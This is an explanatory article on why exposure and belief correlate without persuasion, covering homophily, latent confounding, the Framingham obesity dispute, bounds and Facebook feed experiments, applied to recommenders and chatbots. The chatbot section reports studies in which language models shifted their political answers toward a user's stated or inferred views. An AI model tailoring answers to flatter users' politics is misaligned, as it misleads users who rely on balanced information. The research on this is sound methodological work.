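# Separating Algorithmic Influence from Homophily in Measuring AI Persuasion

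## Why exposure and belief go together even when nothing persuades

AI persuasion is a change in people's beliefs that an AI system causes. Most of the research concerns recommenders, which select and order content for each user on platforms such as Facebook, X and YouTube, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, which reply to whatever the user types. With either, people who see more of one side's content may well hold more of that side's views. Persuasion could explain this pattern, but the pattern also appears when the content persuades nobody, because recommenders pick content that suits the user, and users pick accounts, chatbots and questions that suit them.

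Sociologists met this problem much earlier, when studying friendships. Homophily is the tendency of people to form ties with others who are already like them. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviews a century of evidence for it, in ties ranging from marriage to appearing together in public. In one national US sample, only 8% of adults with two or more confidants named anyone of another race, less than a seventh of what would be expected if people chose confidants at random. People also sort by attitudes and beliefs. Yet mid-century researchers often took people's resemblance to their friends as evidence that the friends had influenced them. Influence, or contagion, is a change in one person's belief or behavior caused by another person, a piece of content or an AI system.

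*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts from the question parents ask, "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" It gives six reasons why a boy named Ian might say yes. Joey might inspire him, or infect him with a parasite that suppresses the fear of falling. The two might be friends because both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because they met in a thrill-seeking club with a public membership list. They might have met through a love of roller coasters, which comes from an unrecorded taste for thrills. Or both might be standing on a bridge that is collapsing. Restraining Joey helps keep Ian from jumping only if Joey would inspire or infect him. An observer who sees only the two boys jump can hardly tell the six explanations apart.

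The unrecorded taste for thrills is a latent trait, a lasting characteristic that affects a person's choices and is missing from the data. It also produces confounding, an association between exposure and outcome that comes from a common cause of both. Knowing who changed first does not remove the confounding. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because injuries have ended their running. Pat gains weight, and some months later so does Lee. To someone who doesn't know about the injuries, the weight gain seems to have spread from one friend to the other, but the injuries explain both the friendship and the weight gains. Something similar could easily happen on a video platform. A man loses his job, starts moving to the political right, clicks on a few right-wing videos and gets more of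 them. Half a year later he reports in a survey that his views have changed. The lost job may explain both the videos and his survey answer, even though the videos came first.

Strictly, homophily concerns ties between people, so it affects a feed directly when users follow accounts like themselves. Exposure to AI systems can also reflect personalization, where the system selects content based on what it has learned about the user, and self-selection, where people choose whether and how to be exposed. All three can make exposure correlate with belief before any persuasion happens.

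### The comparison nobody can observe

Content changed someone's belief if she would have believed something different after seeing other content. Suppose Y(left) is 1 if a user would hold some belief after a month of left-leaning content, and 0 if she would not. Y(right) is defined the same way for the same user, belief and month, but with right-leaning content. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes, and the effect of the content on her is Y(left) − Y(right). We can never observe both, because she lives through the month only once.

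Researchers therefore turn to averages over a population, which they can sometimes recover. But an average can hide effects on individuals. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives the example of a made-up family of twenty Greek gods and heroes. Ten would die if everyone in the family received a heart transplant, and ten would die if no one did. The average effect of the transplant is zero, yet it kills six who would have lived and saves six who would have died. A feed that pushed equal numbers of people in opposite directions would also show no average effect.

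It also matters which average effect a study measures. The estimand is the exact quantity a study tries to measure, specifying whose outcome, under which exposure, and compared with what. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart's *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021) recommends defining it without reference to any statistical model before deciding how to calculate it. "Does the algorithm polarize people?" does not meet that standard. Researchers could instead ask how much the beliefs of current adult users would differ after three months if everyone had the recommender's feed, compared with everyone having posts in order of time. A study comparing left-leaning with right-leaning content has a different estimand, and its answer may differ.

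### A thousand users and no persuasion

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 500 lean left and 500 lean right. Among the left-leaning users, 70% hold a certain belief, compared with 30% of the right-leaning users. A recommender shows 80% of the users in each group content from their own side and shows the other 20% content from the opposite side. We assume the content has no effect on anyone. The users then divide as follows.

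| | Saw left content | Saw right content |
|---|---|---|
| Lean left | 280 of 400 hold the belief (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Lean right | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| All users | 310 of 500 (62%) | 190 of 500 (38%) |

The gap of 24 percentage points in the bottom row comes entirely from who is in each column, not from persuasion. People who lean left make up 80% of those who saw left content and 20% of those who saw right content, a difference of 60 points. Their rate of belief is 40 points higher than that of people who lean right. The gap is the product of these two differences, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Better targeting alone can widen it. If the recommender matched 95% of users to their own side instead of 80%, the gap would grow to 36 points, with persuasion still at zero.

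The general rule, with E for an average over people, is:

E[Y | saw left] − E[Y | saw right] = E[Y(left) − Y(right) | saw left] + (E[Y(right) | saw left] − E[Y(right) | saw right])

The left-hand side is the gap in the data. The first term on the right-hand side is the effect of left content, compared with right content, on the people who saw left content. The bracketed term is the difference there would be between the two audiences if everyone had seen right content. In the example, the effect is 0 and the bracketed term is 24 points, but a correlation gives only their sum.

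If the researcher has recorded each user's leaning, the gap disappears when the table is read across its rows. Whichever content they saw, 70% of people who lean left and 30% of people who lean right hold the belief.

If leaning is latent, we see only the bottom row, and a different world could produce the same row. In that world, leaning has no effect on belief and only content does, so 62% of people who see left content end up with the belief, against 38% of people who see right content. The effect of content is 24 points in that world and zero in the original one, but the records of exposure and belief are identical. The effect is therefore not identified, meaning that the data and stated assumptions are compatible with more than one value of it. With data on a million users, we could estimate the 24-point difference more precisely, but the data would still fit both worlds. Shalizi and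 Thomas proved a general version of this result for social networks.

Most real studies fall in between, with an imperfect measure of leaning such as party registration or a survey answer. Suppose the measure is right for 80% of users, and its errors are unrelated to what the recommender showed them. Comparing users within each recorded leaning then shrinks the gap from 24 points to just under 18. A reader who sees "controlling for political leaning" might take the remaining gap for persuasion, though the true effect is still zero.

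Randomization fixes the comparison because what people see no longer depends on who they are. If a coin flip decides what each of the 1,000 users sees, each column gets about 250 people who lean left and 250 who lean right. About half of each column then holds the belief, and any remaining gap is due to chance. The coin flip balances leaning even if the researcher never records it or thinks of it, and it does the same for job losses, injuries and everything else that nobody measured. Researchers who cannot randomize exposure themselves sometimes look for an instrument, a source of variation such as the weather that affects the outcome only by changing exposure. Even with proper randomization, one person's assignment can affect another person's outcome, a problem called interference.

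People can also ignore their random assignment. Suppose a trial randomly gives 500 of 1,000 users a left-leaning feed, which they can switch off, and the feed changes no one's beliefs. Of the 250 assigned users who lean left, 80% keep the feed; of the 250 who lean right, 20% keep it. Of the 250 users who keep it, 155 (62%) hold the belief, compared with 50% of the group that wasn't given the feed. Comparing these two groups would wrongly suggest that the feed persuaded people by 12 points. The intention-to-treat effect avoids this error by comparing the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied. Here it is zero, because 50% of each assigned group holds the belief. Its drawback is that people who don't see the feed dilute the measured effect. If a feed moved its viewers by 10 points but reached only half of the people assigned to it, the intention-to-treat effect would be 5 points.

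### Recommenders: traits the researcher cannot see

The invented recommender had access to each user's leaning, whereas real ones infer something like it from behavior. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) explains a common method that starts with a large table recording which users engaged with which posts. The method splits the table into two sets of numbers, a list of weights for each user and a matching list of attributes for each post. Multiplying a user's list by a post's list predicts how strongly that user will engage with that post, and the recommender ranks posts by the prediction. If a user's past clicks show a conservative or angry tendency, the weights will reflect it without anyone having to label the user. The company can store those weights, but an outside researcher with a survey and a browsing history usually has neither the weights nor the trait behind them.

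*PUID* (2026), a paper on training recommenders, lists a user's intent, finances and demographics among the hidden factors that affect both what the system shows and how the user responds. Having the company's data does not automatically solve this problem. In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) argue from simulations that engineers reintroduce confounding through ordinary practice, for instance when they split a system into modules that each ignore some of the features the company has recorded.

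This sorting is easy to find. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) examined which users X recommended to different accounts around the 2024 US presidential election. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts mostly got recommendations from their own side, much like the 80% in the invented example, while balanced accounts got a roughly even mix. This is good evidence about exposure, but it doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

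### Chatbots: the user helps to write the exposure

A chatbot user's own words partly determine what the user reads. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) give an example in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*. Suppose people who ask about homework receive more factual answers than people who ask about relationships, and also spend more time with the chatbot. Factual answers will then correlate with engagement in the logs, but the type of question is a confounder, and adding facts to the relationship answers might do nothing or might annoy people. Political questions can raise the same problem because their wording can reveal the asker's opinion.

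Chatbots respond to the opinions users state, and sometimes to a profile of the user alone. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models news items built around 450 policy dilemmas, with or without a profile describing the user as, for example, a "Committed Conservative". Three models, two of which were among the 13 tested, scored the political slant of each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Even when no opinion was stated, the profile moved all 13 models toward the side it suggested. The most changeable, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, moved as far as 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain because the model judges agreed only moderately with human raters on a sample of answers.

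In a log of such conversations, conservatives would have read conservative answers and liberals liberal ones, because the user's politics shaped the text. The correlation need not be positive. When users stated an opinion without a profile, most models leaned toward it, but Kimi K2.5 leaned away from it. Someone who assumed that the text had shaped the users' opinions could conclude from Kimi K2.5's logs that the chatbot drives people away from whatever it tells them.

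Real users rarely tell a model their politics, so it matters whether the model can infer them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging about 90 queries each. They then asked two models to guess each student's politics from the history and to explain ten policy topics with and without it. Students rated the guess as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases for GPT 4.1 Mini and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. The history alone did not bring the explanations closer to a student's views, but they did move closer when the model had guessed correctly, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The sample is small and all students, but it shows how a model's answers can match a user's beliefs without having changed them, because the more accurately the model infers those beliefs,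 the more closely its answers follow them.

People choose whether to use a chatbot, and those who do differ from those who don't. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 61% of US adults under 30 said they use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those 65 and over. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about 56% of adults said they never use chatbots for information about politics. Comparing people who do with people who don't therefore partly compares the young with the old, and probably the curious with the indifferent. People also choose among chatbots when they can. In an experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants picked either a left-leaning or a right-leaning bot to check facts for them. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2%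 of conservatives chose the right-leaning one, so the two bots' users differed politically before either bot had checked anything.

### Influence and harm

A study that overcomes these problems and shows that a system changed people's beliefs has shown influence, but not necessarily harm. A chatbot that talks someone out of a false rumor about polling hours has also influenced that person. Whether influence is harmful depends on whether the resulting beliefs are accurate, whether people knew about the attempt to influence them and consented to it, and what the influence replaced. An hour with a slanted chatbot may replace an hour with a good newspaper or with a worse website. Jain and colleagues face the same issue. They can measure how far an answer moves toward a user's views, but they say that deciding when this mirroring becomes excessive is a normative question.

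## The obesity study and the proof that observation alone is not enough

The best-known attempt to tell influence from homophily without an experiment concerns body weight. The Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948, examines its participants every few years. To find participants again, its staff kept handwritten sheets naming each person's relatives and at least one close friend. Christakis and Fowler (2007), in *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years*, used those sheets to build a network of 12,067 people, made up of 5,124 adults and everyone connected to them. They followed the 5,124 adults through seven examinations between 1971 and 2003.

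Obese people were clustered in the network. People with an obese contact were about 45% more likely to be obese than they would be if obesity were spread randomly across the network. The figure was about 20% for people whose contact's contact was obese, and about 10% one step further out. Christakis and Fowler recognized that clustering alone does not show its cause. Obese people might befriend each other, or something might happen to two friends that makes both gain weight. Or one friend's weight gain might lead to the other's, perhaps by changing what the other regards as a normal weight.

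To separate these explanations they fitted a regression to pairs of people. Say that Ian has named Joey as his friend. Then, for the examination at time t:

log-odds that Ian is obese at t = α + β₁ × (Joey is obese at t) + β₂ × (Joey was obese at t−1) + β₃ × (Ian was obese at t−1) + terms for Ian's age, sex and education and for the examination

The coefficient β₁ is meant to capture influence. The β₂ term is there to control for homophily, because if obese people pick obese friends, Joey's weight at the previous examination should already reflect that. The β₃ term is meant to account for any lasting tendency Ian has to be heavy or thin.

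A person's risk of becoming obese was 57% higher if a friend became obese. The increase was 40% for adult siblings and 37% for spouses. The study found no association between next-door neighbors, and the association between friends was as strong when they lived hundreds of miles apart as when they lived close by. This counts against a local cause such as a new restaurant.

Christakis and Fowler's main argument for influence rested on who had named whom as a friend. When Ian and Joey had named each other, the increase was 171%. When only Joey had named Ian, Joey's weight gain made no statistically significant difference to Ian. They reasoned that an outside event that made both friends gain weight should produce the same association whoever did the naming. Influence, however, should run from the named friend to the one who named him, because people probably name friends they esteem and imitate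 people they esteem.

### Catching height from a friend

In *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008) ran the same kind of regression on things that friends can hardly pass on to each other. Their data included 4,300 to 5,400 adolescents from Add Health, a US survey that asked teenagers to name their friends. In the blog post *Is Height Contagious?*, Hainmueller (2009) compared this to a placebo test, because a method that isolates influence should find none here.

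Cohen-Cole and Fletcher found that each extra inch of a friend's height was associated with an extra 0.18 inches in the teenager's own height (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.26). A friend's acne was associated with 62% higher odds of acne, and a friend's headaches with 47% higher odds of headaches, but both confidence intervals included the possibility of no effect, so only the height result is a clear false positive. After adjustment for the adolescents' environment, all three associations shrank and none was statistically significant.

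In a companion paper, Cohen-Cole and Fletcher looked at obesity in the same survey and concluded that it did not spread. Fowler and Christakis (2008) replied in *Estimating peer effects on health in social networks*. They pointed out that three of the paper's five analyses gave a significant effect of about the Framingham size, and that the confidence intervals of all five contained the Framingham estimate. In their own analysis of Add Health, an extra point of body-mass index in a named friend was associated with an extra 0.033 of a point in the person who named that friend (p = 0.02). In the other direction the figure was 0.002 (p = 0.90). They also suggested that people might copy each other's symptoms, including headaches, which would make headaches a poor placebo.

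The first half of this reply is strong, because failing to find an effect is different from showing that there is none. But the second half wrongly takes a difference between two estimates to show a real difference. Each of the two coefficients has a standard error of 0.014, so if the estimates are independent, the difference of 0.031 between them has a standard error of about 0.02 and could easily be chance.

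The mathematician Russell Lyons made the same criticism of the Framingham study. *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis* (Lyons, 2010) reports that the increase when only Joey named Ian was 13%, with an interval from about −28% to 68%. The 13% and 57% estimates each fall within the other's interval. The gap between 13% and the 171% for mutual friends is harder to attribute to chance, because their intervals barely overlap.

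But similarity can explain that ordering too. Suppose that everyone names the person most like himself, and that nobody influences anybody. If Ian names Joey, then Joey is the person most like Ian. The people who named Ian are usually less like him, since Ian found someone closer. Pairs who name each other are generally the most alike. Friends' weights will therefore be most strongly correlated in mutual friendships, less so when only Ian named the other person, and least when only the other person named Ian. The Framingham data showed this order. The same argument applies if "closest" means living nearby, so the order does not rule out a shared environment either.

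Lyons also showed that the regression is internally inconsistent. Suppose Ian names Joey, and Joey names someone else. In Ian's equation, Joey's current obesity multiplies Ian's odds of obesity by some factor. In Joey's equation, Ian's obesity makes no difference to Joey's odds. But an odds ratio is symmetric, so if learning Joey's weight changes the odds for Ian, learning Ian's must change the odds for Joey by the same factor. Both equations can hold only if β₁ is zero, which means no influence.

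VanderWeele, Ogburn and Tchetgen Tchetgen partly solve this last problem in *Why and When "Flawed" Social Network Analyses Still Yield Valid Tests*. They show that if the regression uses the friend's weight from one examination earlier, the contradiction disappears whenever there is no contagion. In some settings the regression then gives a valid test of whether contagion exists, though its estimate of the size may still be wrong. This change does not address the problem of friends who were alike from the start.

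### Manski's mirror

Economists had met a similar difficulty in groups. Charles Manski described it in 1993 and called it the reflection problem, after a person and a mirror image that move together, so that their movements alone don't reveal which causes which. Suppose a pupil's test score y depends on the family's income x, on the average income in the class, and on the average score in the class:

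y = α + β × (class average of y) + γ × (class average of x) + η × x

Here β is the influence of classmates' scores, and γ is the effect of whatever else comes with rich classmates, such as better equipment. Averaging both sides over the class shows that its average score equals [α + (γ + η) × average income] / (1 − β), so the average score adds no information once we know average income. We can estimate η and the total association with average income, (γ + βη)/(1 − β), from the data, but we can't separate β from γ. If η and the total are both 1, classmates' scores could have a strong influence (β = 0.5 and γ = 0) or none (β = 0 and γ = 1).

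Shalizi and Thomas note that Manski's result concerns the average of a group, while in a friendship network each person has different contacts. They prove that this extra detail is still not enough to identify influence if friends resemble each other in ways nobody recorded.

### The path through the friendship

The proof uses four variables. X is a person's latent traits, such as Ian's taste for thrills. Z is a person's recorded traits. Y(t) is behavior at time t, so Yᵢ(t) might be whether Ian jumps off the bridge into the river this summer, and Yⱼ(t−1) whether Joey jumped last summer. A is the tie between two people, where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if Ian considers Joey a friend and 0 otherwise.

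Shalizi and Thomas draw the causes as arrows. Each boy's X points to his own behavior in every period, and his past behavior points to his present behavior. Both boys' traits point to the tie between them, because boys befriend others like themselves. If influence exists, it is an arrow from one boy's past behavior, Yⱼ(t−1), to the other's present behavior, Yᵢ(t), and it can operate only when the two are friends. The recorded traits Z can be placed almost anywhere in the diagram without changing the result.

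The trouble is that a second route connects Joey's past to Ian's present:

Yⱼ(t−1) ← Xⱼ → Aᵢⱼ ← Xᵢ → Yᵢ(t)

Joey's jump last summer is evidence that he likes thrills. Since he and Ian are friends, it is also evidence that Ian likes thrills, and people who like thrills tend to jump. So Joey's jump predicts Ian's even if Joey has no influence on him.

In the middle of this route, two arrows meet at the tie, A, which makes it a collider, a common effect of two causes. A collider normally blocks a route, but looking only at cases with one value of the collider opens it. For example, two dice are independent, but if we see only the throws in which they match, we can infer either die from the other. Similarly, Joey's tastes need not predict Ian's when people are paired at random, but they do among friends, and anyone who studies influence between friends has to look at friends.

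A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Half of all people like thrills. Each summer, 60% of these thrill-seekers jump, compared with 10% of everyone else. Nobody influences anybody, but 80% of friendships join two people of the same kind. Ian then has a 46% chance of jumping this summer if his friend Joey jumped last summer, and a 29% chance if Joey didn't. If the two were paired at random instead, Ian's chance would be 35% whether or not Joey jumped.

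Controlling for Ian's own past, which was the reasoning behind the lagged terms in the Framingham regression, doesn't solve the problem. Among boys who, like Ian, stayed on the bridge last summer, the chance of jumping this year is still 36% if their friend jumped and 21% if he didn't. One summer on the bridge is weak evidence about Ian's tastes, so Joey's behavior is further evidence about them, and those tastes also affect whether Ian jumps this summer. The problem is worse with data on weight, because a trait can affect how fast people gain weight without affecting what they weigh at the start.

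Letting friendships or traits change over time doesn't close the route either, and it can open others. *The “Unfriending” Problem* (Noel and Nyhan, 2010) shows that if people who grow apart stop being friends, the remaining friends are those who kept changing in step, which can look like influence where there is none. Adding a third boy leaves both halves of the route in place. Assuming that every relationship is linear with independent noise doesn't help either. The spurious association is then the product of three strengths: how closely Joey's past behavior follows his trait, how alike friends are, and how closely Ian's present behavior follows his own trait. If these are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7, the association is about 0.25. Researchers can't subtract it because they haven't observed the traits.

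### Influence in a world without any

Shalizi and Thomas then tested the argument from asymmetry in a simulated world of 400 people who don't influence one another. Each person has a hidden trait between 0 and 1. Acquaintances tend to have similar traits, and each person names one acquaintance as a friend, favoring those whose trait is near the middle of the range. Everyone's outcome starts as a curved function of the trait and then rises twice, by more for people with higher trait values. A regression predicts each person's final outcome from their own earlier outcome and the earlier outcomes of the friend they named and anyone who named them.

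They ran this 5,000 times with new people each time. The coefficient on the named friend's latest outcome should have been negative in about half the runs, but it was negative in 4,010, as if friends made each other's outcomes diverge. The difference between the two directions of naming had the same sign in about 77% of runs, and mutual ties had the largest apparent effect. The asymmetry appears because the people others name differ systematically from those who name them, and because the outcome changes with the trait at different rates across the trait's range.

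This shows that the asymmetry can arise without influence, but not that it did in Framingham, where the coefficient was positive. Shalizi and Thomas did not tune their numbers to match real data. Adding more of each person's past outcomes reduced the asymmetry, though it remained significant.

Other simulations have given the method more support. Fowler and Christakis reported that homophily of any strength caused no bias in theirs. *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?* tested this type of regression on simulated people and found that it was good at detecting influence but poor at detecting homophily. The results depend largely on how the simulated people choose their friends. A term for past weight can account for the choice if they choose by current weight, but not if they choose by a hidden trait that keeps changing their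 weight afterwards. Real data don't record which of the two happened.

Conversely, influence can make a trait look like a cause. In a second simulation, Shalizi and Thomas gave each person one of two social types and let ties form mostly within a type. Each person started with a choice, red or black, decided by a coin flip. At each step, one random person copied the choice of a random neighbor or, very occasionally, did the opposite. Type had no effect on anyone's choice. Yet after a few hundred steps the two types preferred different colors, because people had copied their neighbors, who were mostly of their own type. A regression of color on type gave a significant coefficient, and later in the same run a significant coefficient of the opposite sign. The deviations were much smaller in a network without homophily.

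This matters for ordinary opinion surveys, which have no data on social networks. A pollster who finds that rural people favor some policy may conclude that rural life explains it, when the preference could have begun almost by accident and spread among people who mostly know each other.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not imply that people have no influence on one another. Shalizi (2011), in *Knights, Muddy Boots, and Contagion*, calls that reading silly and points out that the river his neighbors drink from is not why those who grew up in Pittsburgh pronounce "yard" the way they do. The theorem also does not imply that homophily accounts for all, or any particular share, of the resemblance between friends. In a given dataset, the bias could be tiny.

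The proof shows that if some unrecorded trait affects both who befriends whom and how people later behave, no number of observations of friendships and behavior can determine the effect of one friend on another without further assumptions. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning the friend's behavior at random.

In a later review of their own work, *Social Contagion Theory* (2011), Christakis and Fowler grant that their model assumes no unobserved homophily. The dispute is therefore over whether that assumption is close enough to the truth. Thomas (2012), in *The Social Contagion Hypothesis*, remained pessimistic after checking how much the results changed when the model was set up differently. The statistician Tom Snijders, whom Shalizi quotes at length, accepted the theorem but thought that Lyons was asking for perfection. Snijders argued that people choose their friends on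 purpose, and that a science that allowed only random assignment would lose sight of those choices. He preferred models that specify both how people choose friends and how friends influence each other, because such models can separate the two processes if the models are right. Shalizi agreed, provided that researchers check their assumptions rather than adopt them for convenience.

### What each way out must assume

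The most direct remedy is to record what was latent. To close the route, the recorded traits need only carry all of the effect of X on behavior or all of its effect on the tie. For body weight, neither seems achievable. Ogburn's examples of what might bring together two people who will later gain weight include a love of sugary snacks and a fondness for the same celebrity. One large study of an instant-messaging service matched users on 46 characteristics, including features of their networks, but Shalizi and Thomas object that its estimate of influence may still include latent homophily.

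A second remedy is to infer the missing traits from the network itself. If similar people cluster together, a person's place among the clusters is evidence of his traits, and a researcher could compare people in similar places. Shalizi and Thomas warned that this generally reduces the confounding without removing it, and that looking for the wrong kind of cluster may make it worse. McFowland and Shalizi later proved that the bias can be removed from linear models of influence if the network grew according to certain standard models, in which each tie depends on the hidden positions of the two people. In a large enough network, a researcher can then estimate those positions so accurately that controlling for them removes the bias. This requires that the researcher has the right model of tie formation, that the hidden positions include every trait that affects both ties and behavior, and that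 the network contains enough ties to place people. Framingham recorded 0.7 friendships per person, far too few to place anyone with confidence.

A comparison with someone who shares the homophily but can't exert the influence can also help. Elwert and Christakis used ex-wives as this comparison when they studied whether a wife's death hastens her husband's. A man presumably resembles his ex-wife as well as his current wife, so any association between an ex-wife's death and his own measures that resemblance. Any additional association with his current wife's death is presumably influence. This doesn't contradict the proof, where a third person was no help, because here the researcher brings in two outside facts: ex-wives have no influence, and they resemble the man as much as his current wife does. *Regression-based Negative Control of Homophily in Dyadic Peer Effect Analysis*, by Liu and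 Tchetgen Tchetgen, develops the same general idea, known as a negative control, into a regression method.

Shalizi and Thomas also describe how to avoid opening the collider by ignoring the ties. A researcher randomly divides everyone into two halves, tries to predict the behavior of one half from the past behavior of the other, and repeats this with many divisions. If traits affect other people only through visible behavior, successful prediction suggests influence. They admit that the test may have very little power. News that reaches everyone could also distort the results.

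Researchers who can't determine the exact size of an effect may still be able to put upper and lower bounds on it. In the previous section's invented feed, 310 of the 500 users who saw left-leaning content held a given belief, as did 190 of the 500 who saw right-leaning content. Nobody knows what each group would have believed after seeing the other content. Assuming the two most extreme possibilities puts the average effect anywhere from −38 to +62 percentage points. Bounds of this kind are always 100 points wide and always include zero, so more data can't narrow them or show whether the effect is positive or negative.

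We can narrow the range by adding assumptions. Suppose that if both groups saw the same content, the people who actually saw left-leaning content would be at least as likely as the others to hold the belief. Then the effect can't exceed the observed gap of 24 points. If we also assume that content never pushes anyone away from its own side, the effect can't be below zero. The range is then 0 to 24 points, so the feed may have persuaded nobody or may explain the whole gap.

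For networks, Shalizi and Thomas left the search for useful bounds to future research, noting that a regression coefficient alone can't give one. *Ruling out latent homophily in social networks* draws on a related idea from physics, Bell's inequalities, which limit how strongly two measurements can agree if a hidden common property explains them. The paper seeks a similar inequality for friends, so that agreement beyond the limit would rule out latent homophily as the whole explanation.

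Sensitivity analysis turns the question around and asks how strong a hidden trait would have to be to explain the result away. In a simple version, the trait multiplies the risk of obesity by g. It is present in a share p₁ of people whose friend became obese, and in a share p₀ of people whose friend did not. With no influence at all, the first group's risk will exceed the second's by a factor of

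[1 + (g − 1)p₁] / [1 + (g − 1)p₀]

If a trait triples the risk of obesity, and 60% of the first group have it compared with 20% of the second, the first group's risk is 2.2/1.4, or 1.57, times the second's. This accounts for the whole 57% increase found in Framingham. Even if such a strong and unevenly spread trait seems unlikely, the confidence interval reaches down to 6%, and a trait that raises the risk by half could produce that increase if 33% of one group and 20% of the other had it.

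*Sensitivity analysis for contagion effects in social networks* (VanderWeele, 2011) applied this kind of reasoning to the published findings. The effects for obesity and for giving up smoking were reasonably robust, and those for happiness and loneliness somewhat less so, but latent homophily or a shared environment could easily explain away the supposed effects for height, acne and headaches. This somewhat weakens the height study's challenge, because a flaw that invalidates one finding may not invalidate another. Still, the analysis can't show whether a hidden trait of the required strength exists. Shalizi prefers bounds, arguing that many sensitivity analyses rest on almost as many unchecked assumptions as the models they are meant to check.

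### From a friend to a feed

Little in the proof depends on Joey being a person. We can replace him with a video, and replace his tie to Ian with a recommender showing Ian that video.

| Step in the proof | Between friends | In a feed |
|---|---|---|
| A latent trait affects later behavior | A taste for thrills leads Ian to jump | A political leaning affects what Ian believes |
| The trait also affects the tie | Ian befriends people with similar tastes | Ian's leaning affects his clicks, which affect what he sees |
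| Looking only at existing ties links the two sides | Joey's tastes reveal Ian's | The slant of the videos shown to Ian reveals his leaning |
| Nobody recorded how the trait affected the tie | Usually true | Sometimes false |

The first three steps also apply to feeds, so a feed's slant will predict its user's later beliefs even if no video persuades anyone. The feed case is simpler in the short term because a finished video can't change its slant to match Ian. Over longer periods, though, the people who make videos learn what their audiences like and can adjust new videos to match.

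Feeds differ from friendships at the last step. Nobody has a complete list of what drew Ian to Joey, but Ian's leaning can affect a recommender's selection only through its inputs, such as his clicks, his viewing times and the accounts he follows. If the company keeps every input the recommender used, the log contains everything through which his leaning could have affected the selection. This meets the second of the two conditions under which recorded traits close the route.

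In the invented feed, as before, 70% of the 500 left-leaning users and 30% of the 500 right-leaning users hold the belief, and content persuades nobody. This time the recommender uses only click histories, which match the user's leaning in 80% of cases. It shows content matching the clicks 90% of the time and the opposite content otherwise, for reasons unrelated to the user. Overall, belief differs by about 19 points between those who saw left-leaning content and those who saw right-leaning content. Comparing users whose clicks lean the same way removes this gap, even though nobody recorded their actual leanings. Among the 500 users with left-leaning clicks, 62% hold the belief whichever content they saw, and among the 500 with right-leaning clicks, 38% do.

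The clicks are right for 80% of users, the same as the measure of leaning in the previous section. Controlling for that measure left a false effect of almost 18 points. Controlling for clicks works because the recommender used only the clicks, whereas in the earlier example it used each user's true leaning, which the researcher did not know.

The remedy depends on that 10% of mismatched content. If the recommender always matched users' past clicks, users with the same history would all see the same side, and there would be nobody to compare them with. Some systems vary their choices at random, which gives researchers usable comparisons. The log also has to cover every stage of the selection, including the separate modules that Merkov and colleagues warn about. Outside researchers rarely have such a log.

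Today's clicks are partly a result of last month's feed. Comparing users with identical histories up to today therefore isolates the effect of the next video, but leaves out any effect that months of earlier videos may have had on both clicks and beliefs. Estimating the effect of the whole period requires a record of the inputs at every step and a method that doesn't treat the feed's earlier effects as fixed traits of the user.

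And the log accounts only for what the system chose. Ian may search for a candidate by name, or scroll past one video and watch the next to the end, because of something a colleague said at lunch. His reasons for these choices are as hidden as his reasons for befriending Joey, so the proof applies in full to this part of what he sees.

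## Link sharing and voting: two experiments on Facebook friends

The Framingham researchers could only observe what passed between friends. Facebook can control some of it, because its news feed determines much of what users learn about their friends' activity on the site. In 2010 the company ran two very large experiments that randomly varied what users saw. One hid links that friends had shared, and the other put a message about voting at the top of the feed on Election Day. The link experiment also let researchers check how well the usual non-experimental methods work.

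### Hiding a friend's link

When a Facebook user shares a link to a web page, it normally appears in friends' feeds. If a friend then shares the same page, she may have found it there, or the two may read the same newspaper. In *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion*, Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues (2012) separated these explanations by hiding some links. When a friend's link was due to appear in a participant's feed, Facebook's software could randomly assign that person and link to a "feed" or a "no feed" group. A link in the "no feed" group stayed out of that person's feed even if more of her friends shared it later, though she could still find the page elsewhere. The experiment ran for seven weeks and covered 253 million users and 76 million links.

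People shared 0.191% of the links they were shown and 0.025% of the links hidden from them. By the paper's estimate, seeing a link in the feed made people 7.37 times as likely to share it (95% confidence interval 7.23 to 7.72). Homophily can't explain the difference, because the software hid links at random. It can explain some of the sharing of hidden links, but so can friends' influence outside the feed, such as an email or a conversation. The 0.025% is therefore an upper limit on how much sharing comes from friends being alike. The difference between the two rates is a lower limit on how much comes from friends' influence, because it leaves out influence outside the feed.

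Sharing of hidden links also showed patterns that observers often read as signs of influence. People who shared a link after a friend did typically did so soon afterwards, even when the feed had not shown it to them. The median delay was 20 hours for hidden links and 6 hours for visible ones. People were also more likely to share a hidden link if several friends had shared it, or if the friend who shared it was close. They were 2.83 times as likely to share a visible link from a friend who had recently commented on their posts three times as from a friend who had not commented at all. For hidden links, the ratio was 3.84. Without the hidden links for comparison, an observer might have attributed the 2.83 to the persuasiveness of close friends, but closeness predicted sharing even better when the feed could have had no effect.

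Close friends had more influence per link, but there were so many more distant friends that they accounted for most of the influence overall.

### Grading the methods people use without an experiment

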